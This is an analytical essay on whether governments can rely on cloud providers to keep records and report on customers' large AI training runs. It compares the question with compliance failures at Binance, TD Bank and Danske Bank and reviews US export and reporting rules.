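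They consider record keeping highly feasible and identity checks probably feasible. Providers cannot currently check which model a customer runs, or what training data the customer uses, without reading confidential material. A provider can therefore cut off a customer's whole account but cannot reliably block one forbidden model.

Heim and colleagues treat reporting as separate from all four roles. They argue that in many cases a provider should keep the information and hand it over only when an existing legal power, such as a warrant, requires it. For some events, such as a large training run, a regulator might require the provider to report without waiting for a request.

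A duty to report can inform the government earlier than a duty to keep records. For example, a company might train a powerful model in March that someone uses in a crime in October. If the provider only keeps records, investigators can go to it in October and learn who rented the chips, but nobody would look at the records without a crime or a tip. If the provider must report large training runs, the government hears about the model in the spring and can ask how the developer tested it.

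Proactive reporting is harder for the provider, which has to recognise the training run while it is happening or soon afterwards. Stored records, if complete, let someone else identify the run later. TD Bank's ledgers, for instance, were still available after the bank had failed to monitor them.

The proposal also includes anonymous totals of the computing power that different sectors use. The government could use these totals for planning but not to identify a developer who ignored the rules.

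### The American identification rule that stalled

In Executive Order 13984, signed in January 2021, President Trump told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The aim was to stop hackers from renting American servers anonymously. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained powerful AI models.

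On January 29, 2024, the department proposed a rule covering both, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence*. It would have applied to American cloud providers and their foreign resellers. It did not cover domestic customers, although Heim and colleagues wanted to include those with the largest workloads.

A provider would have had to report a transaction when it had "knowledge" that the transaction could result in a foreign person training a large model with potential for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that knowledge included awareness of a high probability, which the government could infer from willful blindness. This is narrower than the standard for banks, which must also report what they have reason to suspect, so a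 provider that carelessly missed obvious signs might not have broken any rule.

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which removed the main basis for reporting training runs. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the Commerce Department could still have finished the rule on identity checks, but it does not appear to have done so. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

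### The export rule of November 2026

A duty did arrive through export controls. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, did not count cloud services as exports. That month the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate such rentals, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports. The bill had not passed the Senate by November 17, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

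Without waiting for it, BIS issued an interim rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives a "significant volume" of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Those countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

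The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. TechCrunch calculated that this equals the maximum power of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS counts the capacity a customer can use at once, whereas Egan and Heim wanted to count the total operations a customer performs over time. At full speed, 750 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The BIS threshold therefore covers much smaller customers than the executive order did, but only those with the listed headquarters.

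Suppose a data centre in Japan rents 1,000 H100s to a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. The operator needs a licence, even if it bought the chips years ago for other customers. If it rents out only 600, it needs none. BIS adds up capacity only across linked data centres, so if the company rents 600 chips from each of two unconnected operators, neither passes the threshold because of that company's rental alone.

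To apply the rule, an operator must know who ultimately owns its customers. BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on this ownership. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve that warning sign before shipping.

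When an overseas data centre sends an exporter orderly records of its customer checks, the exporter has difficulty telling whether they are true. The American banks had much the same difficulty with Danske Bank's Estonian branch.

The rule also lets exporters send chips to American-owned users in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without a licence if they file monthly reports naming the parties, their parent companies, the destination, and the product, speed and number of the chips. These reports show where the chips went, but not who used them afterwards or for what.

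ABP Live, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Nvidia's own limit is no substitute for the legal test, because a data centre with 10,000 H100s could stay within it while renting 4,900 to a Chinese company, more than six times the amount that requires a licence.

The rule's future is uncertain. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites this history in questioning whether existing law allows the rule. BIS now maintains that renting computing capacity to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly disbelieves this.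 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and operators already serving Chinese companies have until about February 17 to get a licence.

### Who has a duty today

| Measure | Who would have to act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
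| Identity checks and reports on foreign customers' training runs (proposed January 2024) | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Apparently never made final |
| Remote Access Security Act | Companies that give foreigners remote access to controlled chips | Passed by the House only |
| BIS rule on remote access | Chip exporters and data centres abroad | In force |
| EU reports on data-centre energy use | Operators with at least 500 kilowatts of IT capacity | In force |
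| EU AI Act, notice of very large models | The developer of the model | In force |

The BIS rule is the only measure here that makes firms collect and keep information about customers who buy computing power, and it is meant to find Chinese and other restricted owners. It does not require anyone to report that an American, British or Indian company has trained a large model.

The European duties cover related subjects. Data-centre operators report energy use, data traffic and similar figures, but nobody could use these to work out what one customer did. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, but the cloud company that supplied the chips does not have to confirm the figure. Malaysia may go further on hardware. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their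 AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

Under general law, providers must also answer warrants and obey sanctions, and they keep billing records for tax and accounting. Investigators could already obtain much of the information in the first table for one named customer, but they could not count on every provider keeping the same records for the same length of time.

### A million reports that police could not use

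The closest parallel to suspicious activity reports in the technology industry is the reporting of child sexual abuse material. American law requires online services to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that runs a clearinghouse called the CyberTipline and passes reports to the police. Companies must report the material they know about but have no duty to search for it, whereas banks must actively look for suspicious activity. The American statute therefore requires less than Heim and colleagues suggest when they describe such laws as obliging compute providers to detect and report the material.

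Companies nevertheless file millions of reports. NCMEC's *The work never stops* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing more than 61.8 million images, videos and other files. NCMEC says the number of reports connected to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 1.5 million AI-related reports, and none of these contained information that the police could act on. They made up about 5 percent of all reports to the CyberTipline that year. Some reports from other companies probably lacked detail too, so 5 percent is a minimum for the share the police could not use.

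Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, reported that all 380,000 of Amazon's reports from the first half of 2025 concerned known images of real victims, not AI-generated material. Amazon had scanned data it meant to use for training AI models and compared the files' digital fingerprints, called hashes, with a database of known abuse images. Many readers had mistaken the figures for evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images.

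Amazon says it obtained the data from outside sources. It told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024, when it set up the reporting channel, that its reports would lack the detail needed for action (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that Amazon's spokesperson did not explain how the company had obtained the data or why it lacked this information. An investigator would want to know which website an image came from, but outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon never recorded that or did not keep it.

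Amazon monitored its data, though the law did not require it to, and reported what it found. It also seems to have been open with NCMEC about the limits of its reports. But it failed to collect or keep the information that would have made the reports useful. This probably broke no law. A compute provider could fail in the same way if it reported a million large workloads but could not name the customers behind them.

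NCMEC is also in an awkward position as the recipient, because Amazon helps to fund it, has a seat on its board, and says it gives the organisation millions of dollars in cloud credits to run essential systems. FinCEN does not depend on banks in this way. NCMEC still published the finding that Amazon's reports were useless to investigators. Without those reports, the total for 2025 would have been about 400,000, still around six times the figure for 2024.

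### Security logs that Microsoft lost

Cloud customers use security logs to see who signed in to their systems and what those users did. For more than two weeks in September 2024, a software fault stopped some of these logs from reaching Microsoft's central storage. The affected products included Entra, which manages sign-ins, and Sentinel, which customers use to detect attacks. A customer whose network was broken into that month might have had no record of it. Microsoft said the fault arose while it was fixing another problem in its log collection, and that no attack was involved.

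Microsoft failed to keep records in this case, although it had strong commercial reasons to keep them, and it told the affected customers. Because the logs served customers rather than the state, the incident is only indirect evidence about compute data. It still shows that an honest, well-resourced provider can lose records through an ordinary software change.

An earlier case reflects worse on Microsoft's candour. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. That September the company published an explanation of how they had probably obtained the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, found in 2024 that Microsoft had later realised it had no evidence for an important part of this explanation. Microsoft told the board this in November 2023 but corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board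 had repeatedly asked about a correction. The company also lacked the logs to establish how the key was stolen, because it had not kept them long enough.

### Google's disappearing chats

Google owns one of the largest cloud businesses, but the evidence about its record keeping comes from lawsuits over its app store, search engine and advertising. American companies that are being sued, or expect to be, must preserve relevant evidence. Google's internal chat system deleted many conversations after 24 hours unless employees turned on chat history, and for years the company left that choice to them.

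In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had failed in its duty to preserve chats relevant to the app-store case. He also found that the company had falsely assured the court in October 2020 that it was taking appropriate steps to preserve evidence, without mentioning the deletions. At the trial that followed, he told jurors they could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case.

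Two other federal judges criticised the same practice. In the 2024 search case, Amit Mehta declined to penalise Google because a penalty would not have changed his decision, but he warned that the company might not escape one next time. Leonie Brinkema reached a similar conclusion in the 2025 advertising case.

Google failed to keep records and, Judge Donato found, also failed to answer truthfully. His findings deserve more weight than the facts in most settlements because Google contested them and he heard witnesses. They are of limited relevance to compute data because they concern employees' messages about Google's own conduct. A company has an obvious reason to let such messages disappear, but less reason to delete a customer's usage records unless it is also that customer's investor or main business partner.

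### Sanctions and export penalties

In April 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay about $3.3 million to OFAC and BIS for breaking sanctions and export rules. OFAC's part covered 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019. Most involved blocked Russian companies, or people in Russian-occupied Crimea, buying or using Microsoft's software and services.

Microsoft often sold through resellers and did not always learn who the final customer was. Its screening also missed some companies owned by sanctioned parties and some names written in Cyrillic or Chinese characters. In one case, after Microsoft rejected a sanctioned company's subsidiary, employees in Russia used a pseudonym for the subsidiary to get orders through. Binance did something similar for its American traders on a larger scale, but at Microsoft local staff were deceiving headquarters.

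Microsoft failed to collect the right information and to monitor its sales properly. It did better on reporting and answering, because once it discovered the problem it reported itself and cooperated. The penalty was about eight minutes of its revenue that year, too little to affect a decision about how much to spend on screening.

Amazon paid OFAC $134,523 in July 2020 over sales to people in Crimea, Iran and Syria, and to others on sanctions lists. Most of the transactions were for low-value retail goods, so the case is weak evidence about its cloud business. The cause was a basic flaw in Amazon's software, which did not recognise an address in "Yalta, Krimea" as being in Crimea because it looked for the usual English spelling. Amazon also failed to report on time several hundred other transactions that a US licence had permitted only on condition of timely reporting.

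## The argument from banks to cloud providers, premise by premise

The case against trusting cloud providers starts from the banks' record and has five premises:

1. Cloud providers would have duties like those of banks.
2. Regulated financial firms have failed at such duties, gravely and for years.
3. They failed because of cost, valuable customers, dispersed responsibility and weak supervision.
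4. Those causes are present in cloud computing.
5. Nothing in cloud computing offsets them.

The conclusion is that governments should not rely on providers' records and reports without checking them.

This is an argument from analogy, so its premises can make the conclusion likely but cannot prove it. The conclusion is also modest, since it could be true even if most providers are honest and would do better than Binance. Someone can therefore reject part of a premise and still have good reason to accept the conclusion.

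### Whether the duties are alike

A bank looks for customers who are breaking the law and hiding it, whereas a company that trains a large AI model is normally doing something legal and often announces the result. If a cloud provider only had to report customers who used more than a set number of computing operations, its reports would be more like currency transaction reports, which depend on an amount, than suspicious activity reports.

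This objection makes the banks' errors of judgement less relevant, but TD Bank also failed at the mechanical duty of reporting cash transactions. Its 564 faulty reports on Da Ying Sze's cash did not identify him as the person who brought it in. A cloud provider could easily make the same mistake, because it knows how much computing power it supplied better than it knows who was behind the order.

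Providers would still have to use some judgement. Heim and colleagues imagine a customer who has used a reportable amount of computing power but says that it trained several smaller models instead of one large one. The provider would have to check whether the usage fitted that explanation, much as a bank asks about an unusual payment. The first premise therefore holds well for collecting information, keeping records and answering truthfully, but only partly for monitoring and reporting.

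### Whether the three cases show enforcement working

The second premise requires only that serious failures happen and last, which the firms' admissions establish. A few large penalties against firms that the authorities caught cannot show how common such failures are, but the premise does not depend on that.

A more serious objection is that enforcement succeeded in these cases. Binance, TD Bank and Danske Bank paid about $9.5 billion in total, after credits for overlapping penalties. Binance and TD Bank also had to accept monitors and review their old transactions. A cloud provider that expected the same treatment would have a good reason to obey the law.

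The main problem with this objection is the delay:

| Firm | Failures began | American settlement | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | July 2017 | November 2023 | Over 6 years |
| TD Bank | 2012, by FinCEN's account | October 2024 | About 12 years |
| Danske Bank | 2007 | December 2022 | About 15 years |

The last figure overstates the supervisors' delay, since Estonia's supervisor acted against Danske's branch in 2015 and the business ended soon afterwards. Even so, eight years had passed by then. A late report can still help convict a money launderer. But a large training run takes months, and a government that wants to know about a powerful model before release gains almost nothing from learning about it six years later.

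The authorities also had evidence that the firms did not control. The public blockchain showed payments from criminal markets to Binance, criminal investigators exposed Sze's network, and Howard Wilkinson reported what he saw inside Danske's branch. A cloud company could have a whistleblower too, but no public ledger records computing power, and a legal training run has no victim who would go to the police. Outsiders may notice a new data centre or a newly released model, but they can't tell from either how many operations the developer used.

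The objection also supports much of the conclusion. Where enforcement worked, it was because officials checked the firms' accounts against other evidence.

### Why the three firms failed

The four causes in the third premise did not matter equally in each case:

| Cause | Binance | TD Bank | Danske Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Secondary | Main cause, through flat budgets | Head office dropped plans to move the branch to its own computer systems |
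| Valuable customers | Main cause, especially large traders | A factor in some accounts | Main cause, since foreign customers brought in nearly all the branch's profit |
| Dispersed responsibility | Minor, since senior managers made the decisions | The American compliance officer did not control the monitoring system | Head office relied on the branch's account of itself |
| Weak supervision | It never registered with FinCEN | The OCC waited years for promised improvements | Two national supervisors shared the work |

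Weak supervision was the only factor that played a large part in all three cases. This is partly true by definition, because a failure can last for years only if nobody with the power to stop it does so.

The third premise is that tight budgets and valuable customers can make a firm fail. The documents support this by showing why managers made particular decisions. TD Bank's executives postponed new monitoring rules because of the work involved, and Binance's chief compliance officer told staff to find out whether a suspicious customer was a VIP before deciding how to treat him. The documents don't show how often these pressures cause failure. A sceptic could point out that every large bank faces them, including banks that report well, so finding the rate would require comparing those banks with ones that report badly.

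### When the provider owns part of its customer

Valuable customers are the cause most clearly present in cloud computing, because the largest providers own shares in the AI developers they would report on. Microsoft held 24 percent of OpenAI in September 2026, down from about 27 percent in October 2025, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Amazon and Google would together own 28.4 percent of Anthropic after its stock market listing, based on a November 2026 filing described in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

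The developers are also major customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) gives the minimum amounts that Anthropic has promised to spend:

| Provider | Developer | Provider's stake | Business between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 24% | $10 billion in revenue for Microsoft, July to September 2026 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.7% after the listing | At least $110 billion from Anthropic through 2036 |
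| Google | Anthropic | 13.7% after the listing | At least $114.5 billion from Anthropic through 2033 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Not given | $44.9 billion from Anthropic |

The $10 billion was about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue that quarter, and more than Microsoft made from Xbox (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, so Microsoft is OpenAI's creditor as well as its shareholder and supplier.

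For comparison, Binance's largest American trader accounted for 12 percent of the exchange's trading volume in one month, and foreign customers produced 99 percent of the profits of Danske's Estonian branch in 2013. Judging by these percentages, which measure different things, Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI seems closer to Binance's on that trader than to the Estonian branch's on its foreign customers.

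Cloud providers that own shares in a developer have a motive to avoid reporting it that banks usually lack. At the price range in Anthropic's filing, Amazon's stake would be worth $135 billion to $150 billion, or about 5 percent of Amazon's own market value. If an honest report led regulators to delay a new model, and the delay reduced Anthropic's value by 5 percent, Amazon would lose about $7 billion on paper, more than twice what TD Bank paid in penalties. That 5 percent loss is hypothetical, and most reports would probably not affect the share price. But a fine that would hurt a bank could be small compared with what a provider could lose on its shares in a developer.

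Amazon's interest in Anthropic is larger than its percentage of the shares because it also holds notes that it could exchange for more. A full exchange would bring it to 23.8 percent. An ownership limit prevents this for now, and Amazon has chosen not to waive it, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Neither Amazon's shares nor Google's carry votes, which limits the two companies' control over Anthropic, but both still gain when its value rises.

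However, a cloud provider can report a customer like Anthropic with little fear of losing it. A bank's customers can move to a bank that asks fewer questions, whereas a developer would gain nothing by moving if every large provider had to report. Anthropic must also pay its minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, and it says that moving its work elsewhere would be "costly, time-consuming". The developer may not mind being reported anyway, since the training run is legal.

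This reply works as long as reports have no unwelcome consequences. If passing a threshold meant safety tests, a licence or a delay, the developer would have a reason to appear to stay below it, and a provider that owned part of the developer would share that reason. The conflict of interest is weaker than at Danske's Estonian branch, which would hardly have made a profit without its suspicious customers, but the conflict would grow as the rules became stricter.

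The conflict can also work against the developer. In its filing, Anthropic calls the cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". It has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI, which develops the rival Grok models and would have to report on Anthropic if a reporting law covered SpaceXAI. A provider that competes with its customer might promptly report the customer's borderline cases but be more lenient with its own models. It would also learn something about the customer's plans. Amazon's incentives are even harder to predict because it also joined a large OpenAI funding round, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft watched OpenAI collect 110 billion dollars* (2026).

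Anthropic acknowledges that its reliance on a few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest", as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The warning is about its access to computing power, not reports to governments. It is still useful evidence that Anthropic, and not just outsiders, sees a possible conflict, although companies list even unlikely risks when they sell shares.

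### Computing that the provider uses itself

Some cloud providers are among the largest users of computing power. In January 2026 Microsoft said it gave its scarce AI chips first to its own products, then to its research teams, and then to Azure customers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*. When a provider trains a model on its own chips, there is no outside customer for it to identify, and nobody who would dispute an inaccurate bill.

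Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a cloud provider's internal use, so that a company cannot escape them by not calling itself a customer. That would close the legal gap, but the company would then be reporting on itself, which relying on providers to report was meant to avoid.

The overlap between cloud providers and AI companies is growing. Anthropic, with 2 percent of the market, and SpaceX's xAI, with 3 percent, have entered the world's ten largest sellers of cloud infrastructure, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). A rule written for cloud companies that monitor AI companies would increasingly apply to cloud companies that also develop AI.

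### Resellers, subsidiaries and missing examiners

Responsibility could be as dispersed in cloud computing as it was at Danske Bank. A provider may sell through a reseller that alone knows the final customer, and it may run its foreign data centres through subsidiaries with their own staff and systems. It can also sell capacity it does not own. Alphabet, for example, has been buying more computing power from other companies to meet customer demand (Qian 2026, *Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet Cloud Comparison*). In such a chain, the firm that signs the contract knows the customer, while the firm that runs the chips has the most detailed record of their use. A law would have to specify which firm reports, because otherwise each might reasonably assume that the other does.

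Supervision would probably be weaker than in banking, at least at first. No body comparable to bank examiners routinely tests what cloud providers record about their customers' use of AI chips. Egan and Heim write that a reporting scheme would need, among other things, new government capacity to administer and enforce it. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that neither the American executive order nor the planned European AI Act had developed practical means such as random inspections.

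The gap may be easier to fill than it sounds, because examining ten large providers would take far fewer people than examining thousands of banks. But examiners are not enough on their own. TD Bank promised the OCC's examiners new monitoring rules for years and never introduced them.

A government could also make an unusually strong threat. Heim and colleagues mention that the state could enforce security rules by making compliance a condition of a licence to buy specialised AI chips. It could enforce reporting rules the same way. A provider that could no longer buy chips would soon lose its best customers, which might worry its managers more than a fine would.

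Cost is the weakest of the four causes for cloud providers, because a provider already has most of the usage data and the duty would concern few customers. A provider could still neglect the work, since connecting its records would take engineers away from projects that earn money. TD Bank's executives made a similar choice when they postponed their monitoring project. The fourth premise therefore holds strongly for valuable customers, dispersed responsibility and weak supervision, but only weakly for cost.

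### What makes providers more reliable

The fifth premise is false as stated, because cloud computing has at least four advantages over banking. The question is how far each reduces the need for checks.

**Three companies provide most cloud infrastructure.** Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 26, 19 and 16 percent of the market in the third quarter of 2026, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). A regulator could cover 61 percent of the market by examining these three. But AI services make up only about a third of this market, so the shares don't show who runs the chips that train AI models.

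Smaller firms matter more in AI than in the cloud market as a whole. Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026) reports that specialist AI clouds had 5 percent of the whole market early in the year and a substantially larger share of its AI segments. If the specialists sold only AI services, their 5 percent would be roughly 15 percent of all AI services. Concentration is also a risk, because a single failure at one of the three largest providers could hide a large part of all training from the government.

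**Few customers operate at the relevant scale.** TD Bank had more than 10 million customers, and its software left 14.6 billion transactions unmonitored. A rule on the largest training runs would concern companies that spend tens of millions of dollars or more on one project. A provider would have few enough of these customers to assign an employee to each, so it could hardly claim that there were too many to monitor.

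But close attention helps only if the firm wants accurate information. Binance's staff gave individual attention to its 22 most active American customers, and used it to help them hide where they were from. Having few customers makes careless mistakes less likely, but it also makes special favours easier.

**Providers measure usage for billing.** A cloud company wants to be paid for every hour a customer uses its chips, and the customer will complain if the bill is too high, so both have a reason to keep the count accurate. Banks have no such incentive to monitor transactions, since nobody pays them for noticing suspicious patterns.

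This is the most valuable of the four advantages, but it works best for ordinary customers who pay by the hour. Under a fixed commitment such as Anthropic's, the bill is a less reliable measure of use, because the customer owes the minimum even if the chips stand idle. A provider's internal use may produce no invoice, and its bill to a reseller may not show how much each of the reseller's clients used. The provider's technical logs could fill these gaps if it kept them, but it would be keeping them for the state, not because its income depended on them.

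**Quantities instead of suspicion.** Two honest employees who can disagree about whether a payment looks suspicious should still agree that 1.2 × 10²⁶ is more than 10²⁶. As with cash reports, an outsider with the same records could repeat the calculation.

But they may disagree about what to count. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model on text and then 4 × 10²⁵ more to improve its reasoning. The two stages pass 10²⁶ only if they are counted together. If the developer rents chips from a different provider for each stage, neither provider can calculate the total without information from the other. Governments have not settled on what to measure. The revoked American order counted the operations that went into a model, while the BIS export rule counts the chip capacity that a customer can use at once. Until a law defines the reportable event, a provider can choose a definition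 that suits it without falsifying any numbers.

Together, these advantages give good reason to expect better records from cloud providers than from the three financial firms, at least for independent customers who rent chips directly. They help much less with a provider's own models, a developer it partly owns or a customer behind a reseller. In these cases the provider also has the strongest incentive to overlook problems or the least ability to detect them.

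A weaker fifth premise, that the advantages of cloud computing do not remove the need for checks where the conflicts are strongest, is therefore enough to support the conclusion. This weaker premise is well supported. The argument gives much less reason to distrust a provider's count of the chips it rented to an unrelated company last month.

### One provider and the developer it partly owns

Suppose a cloud provider owns 24 percent of an AI developer and gets 11 percent of its own revenue from that developer. A law requires the provider to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting every stage of training, and to keep usage records for five years. The percentages match Microsoft's position with OpenAI, but the rest of the example is invented.

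The developer trains its next model in two stages. It rents chips for the first stage directly from the provider. For the second, it uses a foreign reseller, which rents from the provider's subsidiary abroad. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and runs at 40 percent of that, the totals are:

| Stage | Chips | Days | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, at home | 40,000 | 60 | 8.3 × 10²⁵ |
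| Second, abroad | 15,000 | 60 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Both | | | 11.4 × 10²⁵, or 1.14 × 10²⁶ |

The model is reportable, but only to someone who knows that both stages belong to it.

In a Binance-like failure, senior managers see the total approaching the threshold and decide to protect the developer. They suggest the reseller themselves, ask for the order to be placed in an offshore company's name, and tell staff to record the owner as unknown, all by telephone. The provider has never filed a report on a large customer and does not plan to file one.

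A failure like TD's can happen without such a decision. The provider's software adds up each customer's operations, but it reads only the domestic billing system. The subsidiary uses an older system, which lists the second stage under the reseller's name. An engineer points out the gap, and her managers agree that it matters, but they postpone the repair because it would take ten people six months. That year the provider files 25 accurate reports on other models but none on this one, because the software counts only 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations, 17 percent below the threshold.

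In a Danske-like failure, an official reads about the new model and asks the provider whether the model passed the threshold. The provider's head office asks the subsidiary, which asks the reseller, which asks the developer. The developer answers that the second stage was "a separate project". Head office could check this against the subsidiary's logs, but it is negotiating another investment in the developer, so it sends the answer to the official as if it had checked.

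The Binance-like version is the least plausible at a large, established provider, because it requires several managers to break the law knowingly and many employees to keep quiet. Binance was a young company with a dominant founder and had never registered with FinCEN. A provider with thousands of shareholders, a legal department and government contracts has more people who might object. It is easier to imagine a smaller version, in which one executive grants a favoured customer an exception.

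The TD-like version is the most plausible, because it only requires that a needed repair never seem urgent. The evidence from technology firms is thin but points the same way. Microsoft lost security logs through a software fault, and Amazon's sanctions software missed customers in Crimea because of a spelling difference. Bank of America's long failure also came largely from badly adjusted software.

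The provider could easily give a misleading answer, as Danske Bank did. When an official asks about the model, the managers who postponed the repair have to explain what their software covers, and they will be tempted to describe it generously. TD Bank did this when it told the OCC that it had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle, which was literally true but almost useless. The provider's stake in the developer would matter most here, because a full answer could harm both companies.

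In these last two versions, the subsidiary's logs still show the 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, unless someone has deleted them. An outsider able to read the logs and ask the reseller for its client's name could find the missing stage. In the Binance-like version, the logs would show the same operations, but the order would be in an offshore company's name.

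## Which checks would have caught the three failures

A government can leave records with firms and request them when needed (private retention), or it can require firms to send them routinely to a central database. The choice matters less than it seems for Binance, TD Bank and Danske Bank, because a database holds only the records that firms send.

### Keeping records or sending them

FinCEN already runs a central database of SARs and CTRs. But Binance sent it nothing, and the 564 CTRs that TD Bank sent on Da Ying Sze's transactions had the wrong names on them.

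A database still has two advantages. A firm cannot lose or rewrite records it has already sent, and officials can add up records from several firms. Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to report in a standard form partly so that developers cannot escape the rules by splitting their work among several providers.

When firms keep records themselves, much less is exposed about people who have done nothing wrong than when they hand the records to the state, and officials usually need a reason to ask for them. But the firm learns from each request whom the authorities are investigating, and Binance had a procedure for hinting to its best customers that they were under investigation.

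The state could also demand the raw transactions. This might have exposed the gap in TD Bank's monitoring, because officials could have searched the payments and seen how many suspicious ones the bank never reported. The Justice Department's figures imply that TD handled about 15.9 billion transactions from January 2018 to April 2024, or 2.5 billion a year. All American firms together filed about 25 million SARs and CTRs in fiscal 2023, so TD alone would have sent a hundred times as many records. The state would have received records of roughly 20 payments a month for each of TD's 10 million customers, including wages and household bills.

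Even much smaller demands for data meet resistance. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that in November 2026 FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal on US cross-border payments. The proposal would have required firms to collect and pass on identifying information for much smaller payments, and it would have covered cryptocurrency.

| Arrangement | Binance | TD Bank | Danske Bank Estonia |
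|---|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its records | Trades survive, but many customers never gave a name | Ledgers survive | Files survive, many without the true owner |
| The firm sends its reports | The database stays empty | The database holds many reports, some naming the wrong person | The database holds reports on 653 customers |
| The firm sends raw transactions | Officials see payments that the public blockchain mostly showed already | Officials could find what the software missed | Officials see payments between shell companies, but not who owns them |

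Two monthly totals for each type of payment would have exposed TD Bank's gap: how many payments the bank processed and how many its software examined. These totals contain no information about individual customers. They would have had to come directly from the computer systems, because TD's own reviews wrongly reported that the software covered ACH payments.

Volume is a smaller problem for records of computing power. A provider that recorded one customer's total use every hour for 90 days would send 2,160 numbers. The sensitive information would mostly be trade secrets, such as when a company is training its next model. As a compromise, Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could get high-level usage figures on request, while the provider would keep the details unless they were needed for an investigation or court case.

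### Samples drawn from the right list

Examiners cannot read every record, so they take a sample. If 1 percent of a bank's reports contain an error, a random sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance.

The list an examiner samples from can matter more than the size of the sample. TD's software missed 92 percent of transactions, so an examiner who picked three payments at random from the bank's ledger and traced whether the software had read them would almost certainly have found at least one it had missed. Checking 300 of the software's alerts would have revealed nothing about the gap, because every alert concerned a payment the software had read.

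Binance's 2020 audit left out customers who had not identified themselves and covered only accounts that exchanged ordinary money for cryptocurrency, according to FinCEN (2023). A sample of all accounts would quickly have included some with only an email address on file.

Sampling worked at Danske Bank once head office sent auditors from outside Estonia. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, one of them described a "fire raging" after reading only a few customer files.

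An examiner must also be able to recognise an error. A cash report that named TD's account holder instead of Sze looked complete, and an examiner would have needed the branch's camera footage to detect the error.

Sometimes an outsider can test a firm by posing as a customer. In April 2020 a company considering a partnership with Binance opened accounts there using Iranian internet and postal addresses, and a regulator could have run the same test in an afternoon.

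### Records that someone else holds

Matching compares the firm's account with a record that the firm does not control. FinCEN used the blockchain in this way to count Binance's missing reports. FinCEN says it began the investigation itself, without being prompted by an examination or by a disclosure from Binance or the police. FinCEN also checked about half of Binance's brokers against public information and found that six were American firms and another 16 showed clear signs of serving Americans.

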